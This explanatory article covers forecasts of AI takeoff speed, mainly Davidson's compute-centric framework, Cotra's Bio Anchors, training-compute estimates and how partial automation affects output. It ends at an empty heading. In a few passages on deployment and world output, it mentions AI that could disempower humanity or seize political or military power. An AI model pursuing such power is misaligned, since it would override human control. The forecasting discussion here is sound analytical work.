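# AI takeoff speed: how economic impact before AGI, training requirements and timing constrain one another

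## The three claims and the argument that they conflict

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a large effect on the economy to being able to do essentially all the mental work that people do. Forecasters ask when this period will end and, separately, how long it will last. A short takeoff leaves governments and companies little time to respond to early evidence of danger, and gives the technology little time to spread beyond whoever develops it first.

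Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, argued that three claims about this period are hard to hold together. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional:

1. AI systems that fall short of AGI will have huge economic effects, for example by generating tens to hundreds of trillions of dollars a year.
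2. The amount of computation needed to train AGI is not extremely large.
3. Decades will pass between the systems with those huge effects and AGI.

Davidson argues from the first claim that the third is false. If AI is already worth trillions of dollars a year, investors have reason to put far more money into it, and AI systems take over part of AI research. Both make the largest training run (the biggest single computation used to produce an AI model) grow quickly. If AGI needs a training run that is large but not extremely large, developers soon reach the necessary size. Davidson estimates that this takes about ten years, which is too short for the third claim to be true.

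Davidson claims only that the combination is hard to maintain. Each step in the argument is a judgement about what investors, chip makers and researchers would probably do, and any of these judgements could be wrong. For instance, investors might not be able to buy chips fast enough. The claims are also worded loosely enough to leave some room for all three to be true. The top of the range in the first claim, a hundred trillion dollars, was roughly the yearly output of the world economy when he wrote, so it describes a far more drastic change than the bottom.

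### Capabilities and takeoff speed

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber performs cognitive tasks when listening to a customer, working out where the leak is and deciding how to fix it, though turning the wrench is physical work. AGI has to manage essentially all cognitive tasks, so a chatbot that writes good reports but cannot run a building project from an office is not AGI. The definition does not require a single system, so a collection of specialised systems that together covered these tasks would qualify.

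Davidson describes weaker systems by the share of cognitive tasks they can handle, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. If people earned 2% of the world's wages while answering emails, answering emails counts as 2% of all tasks. "20%-AI" is AI that could profitably automate 20% of cognitive tasks within a year spent on engineering and rearranging how people work. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so a fifth of that labour is worth roughly $10 trillion a year, which is the bottom of the range in the first claim.

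Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for it, and 50% was too high, because AI would already be transforming the economy by then. "100%-AI" requires both AGI and enough computers to run it in place of every human worker.

Takeoff speed is the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. If the first arrives in 2030 and the second in 2033, takeoff lasts three years. Some writers use the term for a later stretch, from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. Both 20%-AI and 100%-AI refer to what AI could do. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson separates this capability takeoff from impact takeoff, the growth in AI's actual effects. The first claim is about effects that have occurred, and a system that could add $10 trillion a year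 to world output adds nothing until someone deploys it. The period in the third claim may therefore start some years after 20%-AI exists.

### Measuring a training run

Forecasters measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, such as multiplying two numbers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because training runs vary so widely in size, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be four orders of magnitude larger than PaLM's, or 10,000 times as large.

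Raw FLOP understate progress, because researchers also find algorithms that achieve more with each operation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. The result is the number of FLOP that 2020 algorithms would have needed to do the same thing. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would count as 10²⁷. The training requirement for AGI is the effective compute needed to train it.

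This way of counting relies on Davidson's strong assumption that some quantity of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that quantity. If AGI depends on an insight that no amount of compute can replace, there is no such quantity for the second claim to describe. If the assumption holds, "extremely large" can roughly mean 10³⁸ FLOP or more, because Davidson found it hard to make takeoff last longer than ten years in his model with a lower requirement.

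The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

**effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent**

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with figures. At the time, an Nvidia A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and performed roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $100 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With software ten times as efficient as that of 2020, the run amounts to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Doubling the spending, the FLOP per dollar or the software efficiency doubles the effective compute.

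Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. The full report works through a case in which spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. These rates compound continuously, so their sum of 110% means that effective compute triples each year. If some weaker AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and AGI takes 10³⁶, developers need about 13 years at this pace to cover the six orders of magnitude between them.

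The same arithmetic shows why the second and third claims are difficult to combine. For the interval to last 20 years at that pace, training AGI would have to take about 3.6 billion times as much effective compute as training the weaker system. If the growth rate doubled, the ratio would have to be the square of that number, more than 10¹⁹. The first claim matters because large economic effects are a reason to expect the growth rate to rise. A long interval requires either a very large difference in training requirements or slow growth in training runs, and Davidson argues that the first two claims make both unlikely.

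### From the intelligence explosion to Bio Anchors

The idea that AI might accelerate its own development long predates forecasts based on compute. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast Good's idea as an open question about returns on investment, namely how much intelligence an AI gains when it applies its intelligence to improving itself.

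Yudkowsky compared the possibilities to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron releases on average. For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement produces. If it is well below one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the process fizzles out. If it is slightly above one, AI contributes to a gradual acceleration of the whole economy. If it is far above one, a single system rewrites its own software, acquires more hardware and surpasses people before anyone could build a new chip factory. This last case is the fast or "hard" takeoff, which Yudkowsky defended as a serious possibility.

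Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 for a slow takeoff, in which AI has a considerable effect on world output for several years before its effect becomes overwhelming. Even in this slow takeoff, the world economy doubles within a few years. Scott Alexander's essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but has no sudden jumps. Davidson also expects progress to be continuous but thinks it may be steep. His argument is meant to rule out a takeoff that lasts for decades, which is far slower than either side of this debate had in mind.

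The machinery for turning the question into numbers came from Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, whose 2020 draft report is usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra asked in which year an AI project could afford to train a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That target, "transformative AI", is a somewhat lower bar than AGI. Her forecast has three factors:

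- **The training requirement.** Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation went into producing it. Her estimates depend on what counts as the brain's training. They run from the computation in one person's brain between birth and adulthood to that of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, a spread of about 13 orders of magnitude.
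- **Algorithmic progress.** Better algorithms lower the requirement year by year. Cotra assumed that their efficiency would double every two to three years.
- **Growing training runs.** As Epoch AI explains in its account of the report, Cotra had the price of compute halving every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest run would double every two years, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

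On a graph, the training requirement falls over time while the size of the largest training run rises, and transformative AI arrives where the two lines meet. Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for that date was about 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, her announcement of the work, she described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

### What Davidson added

In Bio Anchors, the two trends follow a fixed schedule regardless of how useful AI has become. Cotra's projected spending would grow by the same amount in 2036 whether AI earned $10 billion or $10 trillion in 2035. In such a model, the first of the three claims has no effect, and whether AGI takes decades depends only on how far AI is from AGI at the model's starting date.

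Davidson replaced the fixed trends with feedback in two ways. First, software and hardware improve in response to research spending rather than at a constant rate. He bases this on growth models from economics, in which a given amount of research usually yields less as a field advances. Second, spending grows faster after what Davidson calls "wake-up", the point at which investors recognise the economic potential of AI.

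The other change is that AI does some of the work before it can do all of it. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, researchers can concentrate on the other half and finish about twice as fast. Automation also raises economic output, which leaves more money for the next training run. To include these partly capable systems, Davidson had to estimate how much compute they need. His "effective FLOP gap" is the ratio of the training requirement for AGI to the requirement for AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Developers need less time to cross a narrower gap.

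He combined these elements in a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, which gives a median takeoff time of about three years. This result supports the argument less than it may seem to, because the model does not include investors' reasons for spending, as Davidson points out. He assumed growth rates for investment before and after wake-up, basing them on cases such as wartime munitions production. A fast takeoff in the simulation therefore cannot confirm that economic effects attract as much investment as the argument requires. The model also leaves out delays in deploying AI, which directly affect whether capable systems have large economic effects.

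The three claims conflict only if several separate conditions hold, and evidence can bear on each. AGI has to require a training run that is within reach, and partial automation has to require a smaller one. Capable systems have to produce economic effects in practice, those effects have to attract investment, and the investment has to lead to more training compute. Automating research has to speed up AI progress noticeably. How long the interval before AGI can last depends on the combined strength of these links.

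## How much training AGI needs, and how much less partial automation needs

The second of the three claims is that AGI does not need an extremely large training run. Nobody has measured how much compute it would need. Davidson expresses this training requirement in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He defines it as the compute that would have let AI researchers train AGI if, in 2020, they had been given far more computers and two to five years to experiment and design a training run. Defined this way, the requirement stays fixed as software improves.

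The length of takeoff also depends on how much less training compute 20%-AI needs than AGI does. Davidson's estimates of this gap and of AGI's training requirement are very uncertain, and they are not independent.

### Estimating the requirement from the brain

Davidson took his range for the requirement from Bio Anchors. According to Epoch AI, Cotra combined six estimates with these weights:

| What the estimate is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
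|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

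Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

The estimates at the two ends are direct counts of operations. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. For the four estimates in the middle, she assumed that AI would need about as many operations as the brain to process a second of experience, then estimated how much experience it would need during training.

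How much training AGI needs depends mostly on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, the amount of data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For judging whether a sentence is true, the horizon is roughly the length of the sentence, but for running a research project it may take months to find out whether a change helped, so each change takes far more compute to evaluate. Lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month, with the same number of changes, multiplies training compute by about 260,000. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

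Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson raised the median to 10³⁶ for AGI because AGI is harder. That is about 300 billion times the compute used in the largest training run when he wrote. Some people thought this was much too high, so he also ran his simulation with a distribution whose median was about 10³¹.

A requirement of 10³¹ is modest by the standards of this debate. A requirement of 10³⁶ is large but still compatible with the second claim, since "extremely large" begins at roughly 10³⁸. Davidson's distribution leaves roughly a one in four chance that the second claim is false. After his adjustment, the estimate with the longest horizons is centred on 10³⁸, so half its weight counts against the claim. The weight above that estimate also counts against it, including the evolution estimate, centred on 10⁴², and the 4% chance Davidson kept that AGI needs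 more compute than evolution used.

### How much less 20%-AI needs

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 20%-AI takes 10³² FLOP to train and AGI takes 10³⁶. The effective FLOP gap is therefore four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from about one to about eight plausible. He drew on several kinds of evidence, none of which measures the gap directly:

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude |
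|---|---|
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 5 |
| Brain size and intelligence | about 2 |
| Longer training horizons | more than 5 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | smaller than otherwise |
| Davidson's overall judgement | about 4 (range 1 to 8) |

The most direct comparison is between language models of different sizes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2 a year earlier, an increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson compared what the two models could do and guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to get from 20%-AI to AGI. He also looked at projections of larger GPT models' performance on language benchmarks, which suggested that some benchmarks would take about four orders of magnitude more compute to solve than others. Since jobs differ from one another more than language tests do, he expected a wider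 gap across the whole economy.

The comparison with brains suggests a much smaller gap. Davidson cites data suggesting that a person with a 10% larger brain has, on average, about five more IQ points. If that relationship continued, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which he thought was enough to cross the gap. A neural network ten times as large usually needs about ten times as much training data, so training it takes about 100 times as much compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude. If the larger network learned from the same amount of experience, as a larger brain would over a lifetime, the gap would be only one order of magnitude. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic, since no human brain comes close to ten times the normal size.

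A more basic problem with using IQ here is also that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, while AI systems can be far better than people at some tasks and useless at others. This unevenness could widen the gap at both ends. AI might perform a fifth of cognitive tasks early because it is unusually good at them, and AGI might arrive late because a few remaining tasks are unusually difficult for AI. Davidson accepts the point about early automation, which is one of his reasons for thinking a gap below two orders of magnitude is unlikely.

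Practical difficulties with partial automation are a reason to doubt that 20%-AI needs much less training than AGI. Davidson cites a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that machine learning could perform some tasks in most occupations but all the tasks in very few. To benefit, employers would usually have to redesign the jobs. If that takes more than a year, the system does not count as 20%-AI, and the first system that does count may need to be able to do nearly the whole job. AI's uneven skills would then delay 20%-AI as well as AGI. How much they widen the gap between the two depends on whether the tasks AI does well can be separated from the rest of the work.

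Horizon length could make the gap very wide. If 20%-AI can be trained with ten-second lessons and AGI needs month-long ones, the difference in horizon alone accounts for five orders of magnitude, or 7.5 if the lessons last one second and one year. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives this argument little weight because he expects 20%-AI to need somewhat longer horizons than these examples assume, and AGI to need shorter ones.

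His figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between these considerations. A much smaller gap would fit poorly with how language models improve as they grow, and one much above five orders of magnitude would fit poorly with the evidence from brains. The compromise is reasonable, but the main reason for not going higher is the brain evidence, which applies least well to AI.

### Why a lower requirement means a narrower gap

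AI developers had not built 20%-AI when Davidson wrote, so it had to require more effective compute than any model already trained. The gap between 20%-AI and AGI therefore has to be smaller than the gap between the largest training run at that time and AGI.

Davidson's summary gives this limit as 7.5 orders of magnitude, based on a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a largest training run of 3 × 10²⁴. This appears to be a mistake, since those figures are 11.5 orders of magnitude apart, and Davidson writes in his full report that the gap can be "no bigger than 12".

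The limit is tighter if the next models are assumed to fall short of 20%-AI. Davidson thought that even a 300-fold increase over the best models of the time, to about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, would not be enough. With AGI at 10³⁶, that leaves a gap of less than nine orders of magnitude. He also extrapolated AI's economic value, which seemed to be doubling about every two years, while training runs grew about tenfold in that time. Starting from systems that could automate at most 1% of cognitive tasks, AI would need more than four doublings to reach 20%. This puts 20%-AI above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and would lower the limit to 7.5 orders of magnitude, which may be where the figure in the summary came from. The limit of nine is safer, because this calculation relies on valuations from market forecasts whose methods Davidson could not vouch for.

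If AGI takes only 10³¹ FLOP and 20%-AI takes more than 10²⁷, the gap must be less than four orders of magnitude. To reflect this constraint in his simulations, Davidson excluded combinations of assumptions that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

This makes it hard to hold all three claims together. A modest training requirement for AGI easily satisfies the second claim but leaves only a small gap between 20%-AI and AGI. The third claim would then be true only if training runs grew very slowly across that gap. A higher requirement allows a wider gap but does not guarantee one, because 20%-AI might also need a very large training run.

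### Where current models are on this scale

Nobody has directly measured how much compute a current model would have needed with 2020 algorithms, but a rough calculation is possible. The largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table multiplies this by different assumptions about how much algorithms have improved since 2020. All the results are arithmetic:

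| Assumed improvement in algorithms | Gain | Effective compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude to 10³¹ | Orders of magnitude to 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years, 2020–2025 | 4× | 2 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| Tripling every year, 2020–2025 | 243× | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Tripling every year, 2020–2026, same size of run | 729× | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.4 | 6.4 |

Davidson assumed the slower rate for AGI. The faster rate is Epoch AI's more recent estimate, which Scott Alexander uses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his 2026 review of Cotra's forecast. Switching between the two rates changes the result by about two orders of magnitude. The faster rate may not apply equally to every skill AGI needs.

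The size of the largest run is uncertain too. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by the forecasting group AI Futures Project of its own scenario, estimated that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but described the uncertainty as extremely wide. Companies may well have trained larger models in 2026, and a run ten times as large would shorten every distance in the table by one order of magnitude.

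If AGI takes 10³¹ FLOP, current models are between one and four orders of magnitude away. If it takes 10³⁶, they are between six and nine away. These distances also affect how wide the gap between 20%-AI and AGI can be. If AGI takes 10³¹ FLOP and the gap is four orders of magnitude, then 20%-AI takes 10²⁷, which current models have passed in every row of the table. Then either AI can already take over a fifth of cognitive tasks with a year of work, or one of the two assumptions is wrong. Someone who thinks current AI falls well short of 20%-AI should expect a narrower gap, a higher requirement for AGI, or both.

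This tension does not arise if AGI needs 10³⁶, because Davidson's best guess for 20%-AI is 10³², more than 100 times the highest estimate in the table.

### Using more thinking time instead of more training

The scale measures only training compute, but a model can also perform better if it has more compute while it works. In an example Davidson gives, OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to each maths problem and select the best one. This improved the results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Since 2024, developers have used this approach much more widely, with "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. If thinking time can replace training to this extent, a forecast based on the size of training runs might put AGI too far in the future.

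Davidson treats thinking time as a partial substitute for training. On his assumptions, by the time a company could afford a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of AGI. A company could therefore stop at a smaller training run and make up the difference by running the weaker model for longer. In one of his examples, a company trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement. It then runs this model on enough computers for 100 billion copies of AGI and gets the output of one billion, so each unit of work takes 100 times as much compute as it would with AGI.

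He estimated that this could reduce the necessary training run by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. A requirement of 10³⁶ would fall to between 10³³ and 10³⁵, which is still far above 10³¹.

This trade has a practical limit, because a company pays for training once but pays for thinking time on every task. Davidson assumed that AGI would run at about 10¹⁶ operations a second with 2020 algorithms. At the A100 rental price in his full report, one copy would cost about $100 an hour. Using 100 times as much compute for the same work would raise this to $10,000 an hour, far more than most human professionals charge. The trade therefore becomes useful for ordinary work only once computing is much cheaper or algorithms are much more efficient, which Davidson expects to happen before AGI. It could be worthwhile earlier for a few very valuable tasks, such as AI research.

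Extra thinking time narrows the effective FLOP gap between 20%-AI and AGI only if it helps more with the hardest tasks than with easier ones. If it lowers both training requirements by the same factor, both arrive sooner but the gap stays the same.

### Whether one number can represent AGI

Some critics object to the whole idea of a training requirement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that Yudkowsky distrusted Cotra's biological comparisons and expected new ideas to make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander illustrates this objection with aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. It would be misleading to describe what changed as more efficient use of the same resources. He replies that no comparable change had occurred in AI by 2026. The closest was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which he considers too small a change to undermine the method.

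This reply is fair, but it covers only progress so far. AGI has to perform essentially all cognitive tasks, so the hardest ones determine how much training it needs. If a few of them depend on an idea nobody has had yet, steady progress on the others is little evidence of how much compute AGI needs. A forecaster who left out the hardest 5% of tasks could get a much lower estimate.

Data may also limit progress on some tasks more than compute does. Davidson acknowledges that his framework leaves out training data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise. He suggests a fuller version could measure a combined distance in compute and data, which developers could cross with either more compute or better data. Investment and automation would speed up the supply of data somewhat, but he points out that the amount of high-quality data is not doubling every one to three years. A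 shortage of data for the last few tasks could lengthen the interval even if the compute requirement were modest.

### How the estimates have held up

Alexander regards Cotra's median forecast of about 2050 as no longer plausible, and attributes most of the error to her assumption about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. She based her figure mainly on a study of image-recognition models, then lowered the rate because she thought a transformative model would be harder to improve. By Alexander's figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that John Crox's 2025 reassessment of Davidson's model, with newer inputs, puts AGI at about 2030.

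These errors are about how quickly developers approach the requirement. They do not show whether the requirement itself is right, which nobody can check until someone trains AGI. Alexander thinks Cotra's estimates fit both the progress since 2020 and how far AI still seems to be from AGI, but the second is an impression. He also argues that the more exotic high and low estimates roughly cancel out, so keeping only the estimate based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast. This makes the forecast less sensitive to Cotra's choice of weights, but it does not test the assumption that the brain's processing power is a good guide to what AI needs.

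Alexander believes that evidence has ruled out the shortest-horizon estimate. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a person would need. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 they could do many that take hours, yet AGI had not arrived. However, METR's measure differs from Cotra's horizon length, which is about how long it takes to get useful feedback during training. The short-horizon estimate also puts the training requirement at about 10³² FLOP, and current models were probably trained with well below that. Their ability to complete hours-long tasks with this much training may even be slight evidence for a lower requirement, since it suggests that learning to do long tasks does not always require waiting equally long for feedback.

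Other models of AI progress offer little independent support for Davidson's number. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that both his model and GATE, a later economic model by Epoch AI, used the Bio Anchors method to estimate their training requirement, so if that method is wrong, both estimates are affected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that compute-based models now place AGI in the 2030s, but that influential models across the field still lack independent validation and forecasters have no resolved forecasts to calibrate against. Language models drafted the review and human researchers checked it.

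## From capable systems to economic effects

After a company trains a system able to do a fifth of the world's mental work, other firms still have to buy it, connect it to their records, check its output and reorganise jobs around it before it changes the economy. Regulators may also have to approve it. The Full Takeoff Model leaves out these steps: AI takes over a task as soon as it can do the task and there are enough computers to run it. Davidson therefore had to judge separately how long deployment would take.

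*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a guess of about three years for getting from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. Its guess for deployment is about ten years, measured from when AI is actually doing 20% of economic tasks to when it is doing more than 95% of them. The deployment guess assumes that AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people responsible for it intend. New technologies such as computers and the internet usually take decades to have a noticeable effect on growth. Workers and organisations that AI would replace will also try to block it, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions, such as those of a government, even with strong evidence that the AI is safe.

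Davidson is not confident about this, because a company with a very capable system might use it to develop better AI instead of selling it, then release a far stronger system later. The economic effects would be small for years and then very sudden. He expects the impact of unaligned AI to grow faster than its capabilities, because the impact of systems able to overpower people would no longer depend on anyone's decision to deploy them.

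### Why the first claim depends on deployment

The first claim is about effects that have occurred, not just what AI could do, so it depends both on when 20%-AI first exists and on how quickly firms put it to use.

Suppose 20%-AI arrives in 2030 and AGI in 2033. If firms need two years to deploy 20%-AI widely, its large effects begin in 2032 and the interval before AGI lasts one year. If they need five years, the effects begin in 2035, two years after AGI, and the first claim is false. Slow deployment therefore delays the start of the interval and shortens it rather than stretching it to decades, unless it also delays AGI by discouraging investors.

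Because of deployment lags, Davidson also expects much less time than his model predicts between AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year and AI that could kill everyone. He thinks the dangerous AI could even come first.

Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year in economic value when someone first develops AI that could disempower humanity. That figure excludes the value of AI's work on AI research. Adding $3 trillion a year corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to be able to perform more than 60% of them, probably more than 85%, before it becomes that dangerous. Developers should have time between those two points to find at least the easy applications. But the first claim requires at least three times as much economic value, so its chance of failing could well be higher than 15%.

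### How much partial automation adds to output

Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks and one worker on each. AI takes over 50 of the tasks, and the workers who did them move to the other 50. Each remaining task now has two workers and produces twice as much. If AI keeps up with them on its own tasks, the output of every task has doubled, and so has total output. In general, when AI takes over a share *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 − *x*, and output is multiplied by

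**1 / (1 − x)**

This is the minimum in Davidson's simple version of his model, because AI has to keep up with people before it counts as having automated a task. Firms can also run far more AI systems than there were workers. The automated tasks then produce more than the others, and the benefit depends on how well extra output from one task makes up for a shortage of another. Economists often describe this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

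**Y = [x · aᵖ + (1 − x) · hᵖ]^(1/p)**

Here *Y* is total output, *a* is the output of each automated task and *h* is the output of each task that people still perform, all measured relative to their level before automation. The exponent *p*, which economists usually write as rho, describes how easily tasks replace one another. If it is 1, any task can fully replace any other. If it is negative, every task is necessary, and even unlimited output from some tasks cannot make up for limited output from the rest.

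Since people concentrate on the remaining tasks, *h* equals 1/(1 − *x*). If firms run unlimited AI and *p* is negative, the term for the automated tasks shrinks to zero. What remains is

**maximum Y = [1 / (1 − x)]^(1 − 1/p)**

Davidson's best guess for *p* is −0.5, based on evidence he considers only weakly relevant. The exponent is then 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum:

| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only keeps up with people | Output with unlimited AI |
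|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The maximum exists because of the Baumol effect. The economist William Baumol observed that live music becomes more expensive over time, even though musicians play no faster, because their wages have to keep up with wages in industries where each worker produces more. Similarly, when AI makes some tasks very cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that still need people.

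If AI has automated half of all tasks and produces ten times as much on each of them as people do on each of theirs, the formula gives a total output 4.6 times its original level, and the automated half earns 24% of all income. If AI produces 100 times as much, output is 6.6 times its original level, but the automated half earns only 9%. AI's share of income is therefore a poor guide to how much it has added to output.

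These figures leave out machines, buildings and other capital. Only about half of income goes to labour, so making labour 25% more productive raises output by roughly 12% if the amount of capital stays the same. That is close to Davidson's figure of $10 trillion a year for 20%-AI. The Full Takeoff Model includes tasks that only capital can do, not people or AI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without any additional capital would raise output only about sixfold, so the figure of 64 in the table is not a forecast.

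The calculation also assumes that workers move to other tasks immediately. If AI took over 20% of tasks and only half of the displaced workers found other work, the minimum gain would fall from 25% to 12.5%. The share *x* includes only tasks that AI has actually taken over. If a system could automate 20% of tasks but firms use it for only 2% of all tasks, it raises output by about 2% when it only keeps up with people.

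### Using world output to measure takeoff

In his 2018 argument for a slow takeoff, Christiano counted takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years and by 100% to double in one. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy takes 23 years to double.

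Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, applied this test to estimates of world output since prehistory. He looked for periods in which output doubled without having doubled earlier within four times that length of time. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. In the later one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The earlier one coincides roughly with the beginnings of agriculture, and the data for it are sparse. A fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would thus be the first such case in about 5,000 years.

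This record may be weak evidence about AI, because AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* treats AI as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. AI then has little effect on total output until it is nearly as large as the rest of the economy, and soon afterwards it accounts for most of output.

A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano, works out when this happens. Suppose AI can fully replace people, so that total output is the sum of AI output and human output, and human output stays constant at 1. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces almost nothing and the total is about 1. Output therefore almost doubles over those four years, and slight growth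 in human output is enough to pass the test. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling starts when the total is only 1.5, so takeoff counts as fast. If AI output grows 2.5-fold every year, the total has already reached 3 when the one-year doubling starts, so takeoff counts as slow.

The reply estimates that AI's output was more than tripling each year, which on its own points to a fast takeoff. But people and AI complement each other, producing more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. AI therefore raises output noticeably before it can replace people, which spreads the growth over more years. Capital such as new computers also takes time to build. Given these effects, the reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%, with most of that probability in cases close to the boundary.

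According to the reply, the most important question is how much revenue AI earns before it transforms the economy. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, takeoff will very likely be slow by this test. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the result depends on how one values AI investments that have not yet paid off. Christiano's test and the first claim are closely related because both require AI to become very valuable before it can replace people.

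Yudkowsky expects the test to fail completely. In a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he predicts that world output will stay on its usual trend until a superintelligent AI abruptly ends it. He argues that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy accounted for the rest of the time it took to reach patients. Similarly, an AI that can drive a car but cannot persuade officials to allow it on the road has little effect on output. He also argues that a slightly worse technology can be far less useful. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, became good enough to start replacing other methods only in its second version.

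The argument about vaccines shows how a capable system could have a small effect, but regulation restricts some tasks more than others. Many office tasks don't need regulatory approval, and such tasks could in principle make up most of Davidson's 20% threshold. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that AI will be useful in almost no large industry until shortly before it becomes superintelligent.

Kokotajlo argues that world output is the wrong measure even if AI develops gradually. Growth speeds up only after firms have deployed the necessary AI, but an AI system, or the people who control it, might seize political or military power sooner. People trying to prevent a catastrophe need to know how much warning they will have, how many developers are close to the frontier and whether the public takes the danger seriously. He notes that European states had gained control of much of the world's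 land and its oceans by 1700, before world output rose sharply during the Industrial Revolution.

Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast compared with earlier millennia, and by about 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but still argued that power could shift before growth accelerated.

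The Baumol effect is another reason for caution, because world output can grow little even when AI's capabilities improve enormously. In the earlier example, where AI has automated half of all tasks, if AI's output per task rises from 100 to 10,000 times the human level, total output rises by less than a fifth, from 6.6 to 7.8 times its original level. World output is still a sensible measure for the first claim, which is about economic effects. One comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a discussion of the economist Eli Dourado's doubts about AI's economic impact, makes the corresponding point about takeoff, that an argument against large economic effects does not settle whether AI's capabilities improve gradually.

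### What firms and programmers have gained so far

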